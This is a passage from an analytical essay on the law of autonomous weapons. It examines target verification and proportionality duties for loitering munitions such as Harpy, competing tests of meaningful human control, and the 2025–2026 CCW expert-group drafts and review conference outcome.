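One remedy is to impose liability without identifying a culprit. The 2021 Dutch report suggested strict liability for states, particularly for technical failures, which would make a state responsible for damage even if it had taken all proper care. States would have to agree to this, and Hoekstra and Ollongren acknowledged that it was not existing law. Cummings proposed ending American manufacturers' protection against claims for battlefield accidents. Either change would give states or manufacturers a reason to prevent mistakes. But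 a state could pay for every mistake made by a weapon that nobody controlled, so liability alone cannot establish premise 3.

### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt's chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), which shares its main title with the later work by Hepworth and colleagues, proposes an "advance control directive" to make advance decisions more deliberate. This document would record what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. Devitt models it on the advance care directive in medicine, which records the treatments patients want if they become unable to decide for themselves.

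The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow down fast engagements and speed up long, uneventful patrols so that people can follow each decision. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. The commander who signs it would need to know the system in detail, and senior officers would need to understand the system's main decision points.

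This works well for B, since its commander has real choices to record. A directive for A could mostly record that the user had read and accepted the designer's limits. That would still be useful, because the designer's knowledge would have to reach the person launching the weapon.

Devitt warns that the medical precedent is discouraging. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition. She sees some hope in that machines, unlike people, can be limited to a few functions and will not change their minds about the agreement. But medical directives often fail because nobody anticipated the situation, and a machine that follows its instructions exactly may make that problem worse. Patients also sign directives for their own treatment, whereas a weapon's limits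 affect nearby civilians who never agreed to them.

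## When the law requires a target to be verified

Anyone who plans an attack has a legal duty to check the target, whether or not limits set in advance count as control. People launch an autonomous weapon before they know which object it will strike. Lawyers disagree about how much of the check a person can finish before activation, and about whether a machine may do the rest.

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone planning an attack or deciding to carry it out must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. In the 1970s, negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to ensure that their targets were military,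 because they thought this was unrealistic. An attacker who does everything feasible and still hits the wrong building has therefore not broken this rule.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway's manual requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where there is "substantial doubt", and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than "mere speculation". Two air forces could each follow their own manual and set different confidence thresholds for the same weapon.

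### Four parts of one duty

Sari divides target verification into four parts:

1. gathering information about the possible target and its situation;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. classifying the target in law;
4. individuation, which means confirming that the particular object about to be struck is the one judged to be a lawful target.

The treaty expressly mentions only the legal classification. Sari infers the other parts from the meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military manuals. Individuation matters most for autonomous weapons. Sari points out in the Lieber Institute article that someone can know mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

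This reading has good support. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", not to types of objective. A 1958 Red Cross draft already required attackers to check both that a target belonged to a military category and that they had duly identified it. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to accept that the general character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and looked at who the targets were in each incident. An attacker who relies on a boundary alone would have trouble meeting that standard, unless everything inside the boundary was a lawful target.

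In a conventional NATO attack, headquarters may approve a target from an intelligence file weeks in advance. Individuation comes at the end, when somebody confirms just before the strike that the object in front of them is the one in the file. Harpy's crew launches without any such object in mind, so the work divides differently:

| Part of verification | What people do before launch | What Harpy does after launch |
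|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect intelligence on enemy radars and the search area | Detects emissions |
| Assessing reliability | Check the intelligence and set the confidence threshold | Compares each signal with the library and rejects poor matches |
| Classifying in law | Decide that the listed types of hostile radar are military objectives | Nothing |
| Individuation | Nothing, because nobody has picked out a radar | Settles on one emitter and dives on it |

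On Sari's account, only the legal classification is complete when the weapon is activated. Even that seems slightly overstated, because people have classified a type of radar, and a particular radar of that type may no longer be a lawful target, like the captured one in the earlier example. Treating the classification as complete assumes that no individual radar will be an exception. That assumption is usually safe for air-defence radars but much less safe for trucks.

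### The Red Cross view: everything at activation

The Red Cross set out its legal position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (December 2025). It holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". With an autonomous weapon, people can therefore make them only before activation. The Red Cross concludes that each engagement is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. In support, it cites the rules on landmines, which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

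This starting point is disputed. Boulanin and colleagues describe several others, including the moment when the weapon identifies a possible target and the moment when it selects one. They also point out that activation is an awkward starting point for a weapon like Harpy, which begins searching only when it reaches a distant area. The United States argued in 2019 that activating a weapon might not in itself be an attack.

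If the attack begins when the weapon is activated, the user has to be satisfied at that point that every possible strike will be lawful. The user has to consider whatever might trigger the weapon anywhere in the search area while it is active, including changes they could reasonably foresee.

Some invented numbers show why such a demanding test leads to strict limits. Suppose that *n* objects could trigger a strike during the search, and that each has an independent chance *q* of being something the law protects at that moment. The chance that every possible strike is lawful is

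(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 50 objects and a 1 per cent chance for each, this is about 61 per cent. Cutting either the number of objects to five or the chance for each to 0.1 per cent raises it to 95 per cent. A smaller search area reduces *n*, and a shorter search reduces both *n* and *q*, since fewer objects turn up and there is less time for their status to change. A cap on the number of attacks changes neither, but it reduces the harm if the user was wrong.

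Restricting the type of target reduces *q*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, and they can gain or lose that status quickly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to carrying ordinary passengers before the strike. Earlier versions of the expert group's text included this restriction, but the draft that went into the final session did not.

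Nathan Wood, who defends advance limits as a form of control, takes a more permissive view in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Wood argues that for military equipment, distinction is largely about recognising objects, which machines can do. Wood accepts that an anti-tank weapon may hit some bulldozers, but argues that its use can still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage. The Red Cross, by contrast, would consider an attack indiscriminate if the user activated a weapon against troop carriers where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

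These positions could lead to different decisions in the earlier example, where ten civilian trucks created an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match. The Red Cross would probably tell the commander not to launch, while Wood would first ask how much the four real targets mattered. Wood's approach is closer to how commanders weigh other risks, but it treats a civilian truck that the weapon aims at much like one parked beside a tank. The law treats those two cases very differently, although it also tolerates honest mistakes.

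### Sari's objections

Sari thinks the Red Cross position is untenable, for three reasons.

The Red Cross lets machines perform technical tasks but reserves legal ones for people. Verification doesn't divide that way, because it is partly factual and partly legal. When Harpy compares a signal with its library, it is gathering and assessing information, which is part of what Article 57 requires.

Sari's main objection is that there is no particular object to verify when the user activates the weapon, so the user cannot complete verification then, however careful they are.

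The remaining objection is that the Red Cross contradicts itself. It warns against classifying objects as military in advance, because attackers have to keep checking. It also says that instructions given beforehand are not enough, and that attackers should collect information up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it. But if the attack begins when the weapon is activated, a weapon that picks its own targets has to do the later checking itself.

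Sari concludes that nobody could lawfully use such a weapon unless the machine performed some of the verification, above all individuation. In Sari's view, Article 57 does not reserve these tasks for people. The people who plan the attack are still responsible for verifying targets, but they may use a machine to do it if the machine does it well enough. If people could feasibly do it more reliably, they normally have to. Where human involvement would create too great a military disadvantage for too little protection, Sari would allow a capable machine to perform all four parts.

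### A reply for the Red Cross

The Red Cross published its paper before Sari's articles appeared, but the paper contains most of a reply.

It draws a subtler line than Sari suggests, allowing a machine to carry out a technical process if a person has judged that process good enough for this attack to be lawful. On that view, Harpy may match signals even though the matching has legal significance, because the commander decides whether the library and the threshold are adequate for this place and this enemy, and Harpy only applies them.

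The charge of contradiction is also weaker than it looks. The Red Cross rejects advance classification "except to some extent" for objects that are military by nature, which are the only targets it would allow. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene after activation where feasible, so the machine need not be the only source of information. This second point doesn't apply to the original Harpy, which operators can't supervise after launch.

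The question of individuation is harder to answer. The Red Cross could say that a user who has checked every possible target has also checked the one that the weapon eventually strikes. For example, a commander who knows that every radar in a stretch of desert belongs to enemy air defences also knows that any radar Harpy finds there will be a lawful target.

This works as long as the weapon does not have to tell targets from other objects. Once there is a civilian transmitter in the area, the commander is relying on Harpy to reject it, so a machine is doing the individuation. The Red Cross would describe the same event as a technical task that a person had judged sufficient. For a weapon like Harpy, much of the dispute is about what to call the machine's work. The two positions differ in substance over better machines, because Sari would delegate more as the technology improves, while the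 Red Cross would still require a person to make the legal judgement.

Boulanin and colleagues describe a middle position, citing papers from Germany, Australia and Britain. On this view, only people are responsible for applying the law, but they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when this makes unlawful harm less likely. Criminal law gives the Red Cross's position some further support. Gaeta argues that when an intelligent autonomous weapon carries out a prohibited attack, the act is always the user's, even if the weapon attacks something the user did not intend. This helps explain why activation matters so much, but it only establishes who attacked, not when they had to verify the target.

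### The view that no such weapon is lawful

If only people may make legal determinations, and a specific target can be singled out only after the weapon is activated, then no weapon that picks its own targets can comply with the law. Sari treats this conclusion as a reason to reject the Red Cross position, but some lawyers accept the conclusion. Sari cites Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion and that automated systems cannot do so.

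The argument is consistent, but it would make the original Harpy unlawful even over an empty desert, along with a ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles. It also fits badly with treaties that restrict anti-vehicle mines without banning them, even though nobody inspects each vehicle before it sets one off. A supporter could answer that states made a special exception for mines, or that the older weapons were always unlawful and nobody objected. Neither the Red Cross nor the states drafting rules in Geneva accept either answer.

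### Proportionality needs more than a match

Even perfect verification would show only that the target is military. Proportionality also depends on who and what is near the target, and on how much destroying it would help the attacker at that moment. Sari therefore argues that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has chosen a target, which happens after activation.

That seems to go too far. The rule forbids launching an attack that may be *expected* to cause excessive harm, and a commander can expect such harm without knowing which radar Harpy will find. If half the radars in the area are beside apartment blocks, the commander already knows enough to call off the launch. But Sari is right that the assessment is still incomplete.

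It would be a mistake for a commander to judge proportionality by averaging civilian deaths across possible strikes. Suppose Harpy is equally likely to find any of 20 radars. Nineteen are in open country, where a strike would kill no civilians, but a strike on the other one would kill 40 people in a school. The expected number of civilian deaths is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, which might look acceptable for an important radar, although the strike beside the school would plainly be disproportionate. The Red Cross test avoids this problem by requiring each possible strike to be proportionate. The commander would have to exclude the school's surroundings from the search area or choose another weapon.

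The assessment of military advantage is more flexible. The Red Cross accepts that when several loitering weapons attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. If the strikes are unrelated, the commander must judge each one separately.

Article 57(3) adds another duty that is hard to fulfil in advance. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Harpy's pre-programmed rules can rank types of radar, but two radars of the same type may differ only in what stands next to them, and Harpy's seeker does not detect that.

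### Three designs and their costs

Sari sees three ways for attackers to meet the duties that remain after activation.

**The weapon can return the decision to a human.** It finds a target, sends back its sensor data, and waits for a person to assess it. This needs a working link, and a radar crew may switch off its radar and drive away during the wait. Sari calls this approach "operationally self-defeating", which seems too strong, since Harpy NG already has a supervised mode. But the person needs the right information, and a radar signal alone would not reveal the school.

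Letting the machine assess whether the expected harm is excessive keeps the weapon fast and needs no communications link. Software might be able to estimate how many people are within range of the blast. It would also have to estimate the military advantage of destroying a radar, which could depend on whether aircraft were due to pass an hour later, and then determine how much harm would be excessive. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states regard this as a technical problem that engineers may eventually solve, while others think that no algorithm can replace human judgement. Nearly everyone agrees that current systems cannot make this judgement.

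A weapon designed to **disengage** breaks off whenever a strike would call for a judgement it cannot make, which is the ambitious form of self-deactivation described earlier. This is technically the least demanding design, but it gives up a lot of military usefulness. Possible damage to civilian property also raises the question of proportionality, so an enemy could protect a radar by parking a civilian car beside it.

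Designers can combine these approaches. A weapon might refer the decision to a person when it has a communications link and disengage when it doesn't. This is slower than attacking immediately, but it doesn't depend on software to weigh lives.

### A weapon with only designer-set limits

In Configuration A, the designer set every limit, but the user still has the legal duty to verify the target because the user decides on the attack. The designer does not normally plan or decide on any particular attack, though the designer's limits can help the user meet that duty.

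The table assumes that A attacks only military vehicles such as tanks, and that it has no link after launch.

| View | Launching A over empty desert | Launching A near a busy town |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Can be lawful, if the user can foresee every possible strike | Unlawful |
| Sari | Can be lawful, if the profile and threshold suit the place | Unlawful unless A can reliably assess the harm or disengage |
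| Wood | Can be lawful | Depends on the expected harm, the advantage and the alternatives |
| No legal judgement by machines | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The Red Cross adds that built-in features, such as a mechanism that disarms the weapon, do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. If the user could feasibly have chosen a weapon that let someone intervene, the law may require that choice. This counts against A even if its error rate is low.

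Although the Red Cross and Sari disagree about what a machine may do, they therefore reach similar conclusions about configuration A in most places. Both would expect its user to know what is inside a circle of 314 square kilometres for the next two hours. If the user cannot know this, the only lawful choices are to launch from somewhere else, wait, or not launch at all. Configuration B's commander has the same duty but can shrink the circle, shorten the search or remove a vehicle type until the duty is manageable.

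## Proposed tests for meaningful human control

A commander can check targets as carefully as the law requires and still lack the control that campaigners and many governments want. Five proposals describe that control precisely enough to be used as tests, although under most of them it is unclear whether some weapons pass.

Configurations A, B and C are good cases for trying the proposed tests. The designer fixes every limit in A, a commander sets the limits for each mission in B, and C adds an operator's veto.

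### Article 36's key elements

The campaign group Article 36 listed four elements in the 2016 background paper in which Moyes explained the phrase "meaningful human control":

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the place where it will operate;
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention;
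- accountability to a certain standard.

The elements depend on each other. An operator who has a stop button but doesn't understand the weapon will press the button at the wrong moments, and even a well-informed operator can do little to control a weapon that behaves erratically.

Article 36 applies the list to individual attacks, because IHL's main duties concern attacks. Moyes worried that governments might stretch the word "attack" until a single human decision covered many strikes over a wide area and a long time. The written legal duties would stay the same, but people would have to exercise judgement far less often.

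The main objection is that the list has no quantities. "Timely" could mean two seconds or two hours, and accountability "to a certain standard" doesn't specify the standard. Two governments could endorse all four elements and field very different weapons. Article 36 replies that states were supposed to negotiate the quantities. That is reasonable for a paper addressed to diplomats, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to decide about a weapon soon.

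The list is quite good as a checklist, though. It would have drawn attention to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who themselves decided to fire but had little accurate information about what else was in the sky.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more theoretical test in a 2018 article, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are morally responsible for an action when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. In this sense, a driver who would brake for a child is in control of the car even if no child steps into the road.

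Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to systems made up of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to test this is to ask whether the system's behaviour would change if one of those reasons changed. Harpy tracks one such reason, since it breaks off its attack when a radar stops transmitting. But if a school bus parked next to the radar, Harpy would still dive, even though the commander would have a new reason not to strike.

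Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This condition isn't met by a colonel who would accept the blame but doesn't know how the seeker works, or by an engineer who fully understands the seeker but thinks only the air force is responsible for its effects.

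Neither condition requires anybody to watch the attack, so a commander who launches B over a desert might satisfy both. An officer with live video might still fail to meet either one by approving whatever the software suggests.

These conditions are hard to build into a machine, so Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more practical properties from them in 2022:

1. The system has an explicit domain in which its operation is morally acceptable, and the machine stays inside it.
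2. The people and the machine have adequate and compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
3. People's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. The machine's actions have an explicit link to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The worked examples were self-driving cars and hiring software, but the properties apply fairly well to weapons. A search area has the first property only if someone chose it for moral as well as tactical reasons. The third property was missing near Karbala in 2003, if Hawley is right that the officer the Army board blamed never meant to fire.

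The difficulty with tracking is deciding whose reasons count. When A's user wants to destroy only one of the five vehicle types it targets, the weapon follows the designer's reasons rather than the user's. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged reasons by how close they are to the action, from an operator's immediate intention to the general aims of a society. This ordering helps people say what they disagree about, but it doesn't determine whose reasons should prevail.

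Critics can also point out that if a machine responded to surrenders and passing buses better than soldiers do, it could fight for a month without anyone making a decision and still track human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that tracing would still require a person who understood the machine, and that control was never supposed to mean constant intervention. This answer is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a person should make each decision to kill.

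### Three roles for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who criticised the Dutch "wider loop", begin with what the person is there to do. They argue that every acceptable arrangement must leave people able to fill three roles:

- A fail-safe actor keeps a malfunction or a surprise from turning into an unlawful attack.
- An accountability attractor is in a position that lets criminal law hold them responsible.
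- A moral agency enactor ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The amount of human involvement needed to fill these roles depends on the weapon, the mission and the place. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale of five levels proposed by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, ordered from most human involvement to least. At the first level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, the person chooses from targets that software has listed. At the third, software selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth, software attacks with no human involvement.

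Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the more demanding levels of human control by default. Lower levels are acceptable only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement, so a government couldn't grant itself one. Defence against incoming missiles is the natural candidate for giving a crew a veto instead of requiring its approval, because the crew often has no time to approve each shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect whoever wants less control to justify it, because nobody can predict very well how these weapons will behave in combat.

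This makes their test much clearer than the others, but until states agreed on an exception, the default would rule out B even over an empty stretch of sea, where a person's approval might add almost nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that states are free to list the empty sea as an exception, and that forbidding a safe weapon for a few years is better than fielding an unsafe one. The strength of that reply depends on what the armed force would use instead. If it would bombard the target with unguided rockets, the delay could lead to more civilian deaths.

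An operator whose only role was to be an "accountability attractor" would be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. The proposal avoids this if the same arrangement must satisfy all three roles, because a fail-safe actor needs time, information and training. An armed force that designated an operator as accountable but did not train them would fail the test.

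### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

SIPRI and the Red Cross took a more practical approach in a joint report in 2020, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Vincent Boulanin and colleagues sorted the things that armed forces can control into three groups:

- the weapon's parameters, such as its target types, area, duration and self-deactivation;
- its surroundings, which users can control by choosing places without civilians or by keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones;
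- supervision, including the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

Armed forces can combine measures from the three groups to suit the situation. The earlier invented search for military trucks produced 0.2 false matches on average. Suppose the commander halves the area, warnings keep four-fifths of the civilian trucks out of what remains, and a veto stops 36 per cent of mistaken attacks. If these effects are independent and each false match would lead to an attack, the expected number of attacks on civilian trucks is

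0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.0128

or about one in every 78 searches. Without the veto it would be one in 50, so supervision adds the least here. Without the warnings it would be about one in 16.

That last figure may be why the approach is hard to apply. An army can fence off the ground around its base, but it can rarely keep civilians off a road behind enemy lines. The reply is that controlling the weapon's surroundings includes refusing to use it where the army can't keep civilians out.

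A more serious problem is that the report doesn't say how far strict controls in one of the three groups can make up for weak controls in another. A commander could claim that a very small search area makes supervision unnecessary, and the report gives no figure that would disprove this. The Red Cross later made its own position firmer, and since 2021 it has called for limits on targets, duration, area and scale, for use only where civilians are absent, and for supervision that lets people intervene in time.

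### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The Red Cross also wants to prohibit two kinds of weapons, regardless of any limits on their use. The first is weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the second is autonomous weapons that target people.

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed wording for the second prohibition to the expert group. The wording would ban developing or using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

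The working paper gives three reasons for the ban. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of striking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and fears that states or armed groups would acquire or modify them for worse purposes. On 3 December, a further post on the organisation's blog, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), repeated the call for a ban.

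A weapon that recognises trucks also kills their drivers, which somewhat weakens the distinction between people and objects. But an army truck usually remains an army truck for the whole search, while a soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds, for example by surrendering. The ban would not cover A, B and C as long as they attack only vehicles. It would cover the drones in Ukraine's 2024 trial if their software looked for soldiers, as the one account of that trial suggests.

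### From the December draft to paragraph 36

The expert group's test, in the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025, is the only one of the five that governments have agreed on. The text said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. It said that states "should" ensure this through five measures, so even this text only advised states on how to comply.

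According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, new drafts followed on 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, before the final report. By July, the control provisions were in paragraph 36. The table tracks the measures most relevant to limits set in advance and a separate clause on production.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Kept: appropriate limits on scale, target types, duration and area |
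| Mission parameters | No significant changes by the system without human intervention | Kept, in paragraph 36(d), with "material" as the term for the size of a change |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-deactivation, or both | Kept, but where feasible |
| Kind of target | Only "military objects", inside a defined perimeter | Target restriction dropped by July |
| Production and transfer | No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Dropped on 3 September |

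The entries on scale and deactivation in the last column follow a news summary of the adopted report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The summary omits the limit on the number of engagements, which was still in the draft on 1 September. The journalist may have simplified the text, but it would be a loss if diplomats had removed this limit, because it is sometimes the most valuable one for a weapon that repeats its mistakes.

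The paragraph number for mission parameters comes from the United Nations transcript of a statement Turkey made on 4 September, a few hours before the adoption. The measure is close to the HALO Act's rule that a weapon may not widen its own limits. According to the United Nations transcript of the previous day's meeting, the group's Chair, In den Bosch, preferred the word "material" because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is not obviously clearer, since a lawyer could argue for or against calling it a material change if a weapon gradually lowers its own threshold from 95 to 94 per cent.

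The loss of the restriction on targets matters more. The December wording was looser than the Red Cross's "military by nature" because Additional Protocol I defines "military objectives" but not "military objects". A government might have interpreted the phrase broadly enough to cover civilian vehicles in temporary military use. Even so, the restriction would have kept these weapons from targeting people and ordinary buildings. The Red Cross proposed a new subparagraph, 36(b) bis, to restore the restriction in the proper legal terms.

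In den Bosch removed the clause on production for a different reason. He said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore cut the whole paragraph and left it for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The clause was one of the few provisions that applied directly to makers and buyers, who set a weapon's fixed limits.

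The Red Cross also failed to get its ban on unpredictable weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, it said in a working paper for the November conference that the ban had wide support but was left out of the final text. The December draft did prohibit using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. That is narrower than the ban the Red Cross wants, because it depends on the circumstances of each use.

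### The word "human"

A small change in word order may matter. The December draft put "human" before "judgement and control", so it naturally applied to both nouns. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to link the word to both. By 4 September, Turkey was referring to "control and human judgment", and in den Bosch used much the same phrase when he presented the adopted report a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

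If the adopted text follows that order, a government could argue that only the judgement has to be human, and that the control could come from software, including limits that a designer fixed years earlier. Other measures in the report make this argument harder, since they require a responsible human chain of command and state that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

Human Rights Watch also wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, and the draft to refer to human rights law, which applies to police forces as well as armies. But it told delegates that these changes could wait for negotiations and asked them to adopt the draft as it was or strengthen it. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch later concluded that the final text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating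 a treaty.

### May people exercise control before the weapon picks a target?

For a consultation in May 2025, In den Bosch asked states whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He also asked whether people could, in certain situations, exercise control more indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If they can, B could be under human control without a link.

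States gave no common answer. Their statements during the final session and the preparatory meeting that followed it show roughly where they stood:

- Turkey said yes, in effect. It understood the text as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised, and it rejected any requirement for constant direct control.
- Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, which would allow control before launch.
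- Cameroon's objection to relying on design and programming alone rules out a designer's limits on their own, but not necessarily a commander's.
- Austria said that humans must always remain in control of these weapons. Greece wanted human judgement and control under an appropriate chain of command, as a separate United Nations transcript records. Neither statement settles the question of timing.

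The listed measures suggest that limits set in advance can be enough. Before launch, people can limit targets, duration and area, and lock the mission parameters. Under the December draft, even deactivation did not require a communications link, because a weapon that switched itself off would meet the requirement. The adopted text doesn't explicitly say that such limits are enough, and a government that thinks they aren't can cite the wording on judgement. But a commander who had taken every listed measure could launch B and claim, with some justification, to have followed the text.

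### Two more years of drafting

The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The conference endorsed the elements but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary rules. The group will recommend one or the other in its 2028 report to the CCW's members.

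日本時事新聞 compares this decision with the proposals that delegates had in front of them:

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
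| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, so this is some progress. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

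The United States argued that voluntary rules would be easier to update and that states could apply them without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough. Turkey had already said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

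Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol quickly. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Britain and China welcomed the September report and called for a new mandate that could win consensus, but neither committed to a treaty in those statements.

*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts a majority of states as supporters of a treaty. JURIST makes the weaker claim that these 98 states are "supporting or open to" negotiating one. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

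The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so one government can block a protocol in 2028 just as it could in 2026. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it.

The group will build the new instrument on the September elements, so paragraph 36 is now the most likely starting point for any agreed test of control. The group's next session begins on 1 March 2027.

### The five tests applied to A, B and C

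The tests depend on circumstances, so a comparison needs a common setting. This one assumes that all three weapons search for military vehicles in thinly populated farmland with some civilian traffic. A's search time is fixed at two hours, while the commanders of B and C may choose a shorter time. All the users are well trained, and C's operator has live video and enough time to veto an attack.

| Test | A: designer's limits | B: commander's limits | C: commander's limits and a veto |
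|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's key elements | Probably fails | Too vague | Probably passes |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably fails | Too vague | Probably passes |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's roles | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless states agree on an exception |
| Red Cross and SIPRI's combination | Probably fails | Too vague | Probably passes |
| Expert group's text | Too vague | Probably passes | Passes |

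**Article 36's key elements.** A's user can know how the weapon works, but cannot intervene for two hours or adjust any limit to suit the traffic. That seems too little control for "timely" action, though the paper gives no figure for it. B's commander could restrict the search to ten minutes over one field, which many people would accept as a single attack under human judgement. Far fewer would accept two hours over several villages, and the elements don't specify where between the two a search stops qualifying. C's operator can intervene in time, which meets the 2016 list but would not meet Article 36's original demand that an operator start each attack by a positive action.

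**Tracking and tracing.** All three systems can readily meet the tracing condition, because a well-trained user or commander can understand the weapon and accept responsibility for it. They differ on tracking. A cannot respond to a user who wants to spare one of its five vehicle types. B responds to the reasons its commander expressed in the limits, but not to later ones, such as a tank crew's surrender. In C, the operator can see the surrender and act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how many relevant reasons a system may miss before it counts as out of control, so their test doesn't settle whether B is under meaningful human control.

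**Amoroso and Tamburrini's roles.** Once A or B is in the air, no person can act as a fail-safe, so both fail this test. C allows the operator a veto, which is less human control than the default levels require. It would pass only if states listed this kind of use as an exception, and hunting vehicles across farmland is not much like shooting down missiles over a ship. A modified C that needed the operator's approval for every attack would come much closer to passing.

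**Red Cross and SIPRI's combination.** A has limits on the weapon but no supervision, and almost no limits on its surroundings apart from the choice of launch point. B's commander can control the weapon's parameters and where it is used. The 2020 report leaves open whether this makes up for the lack of supervision, but the Red Cross's later position would probably count against B. C has all three kinds of measures, but the civilian traffic leaves some doubt, since the Red Cross would allow these weapons only where there are no civilians.

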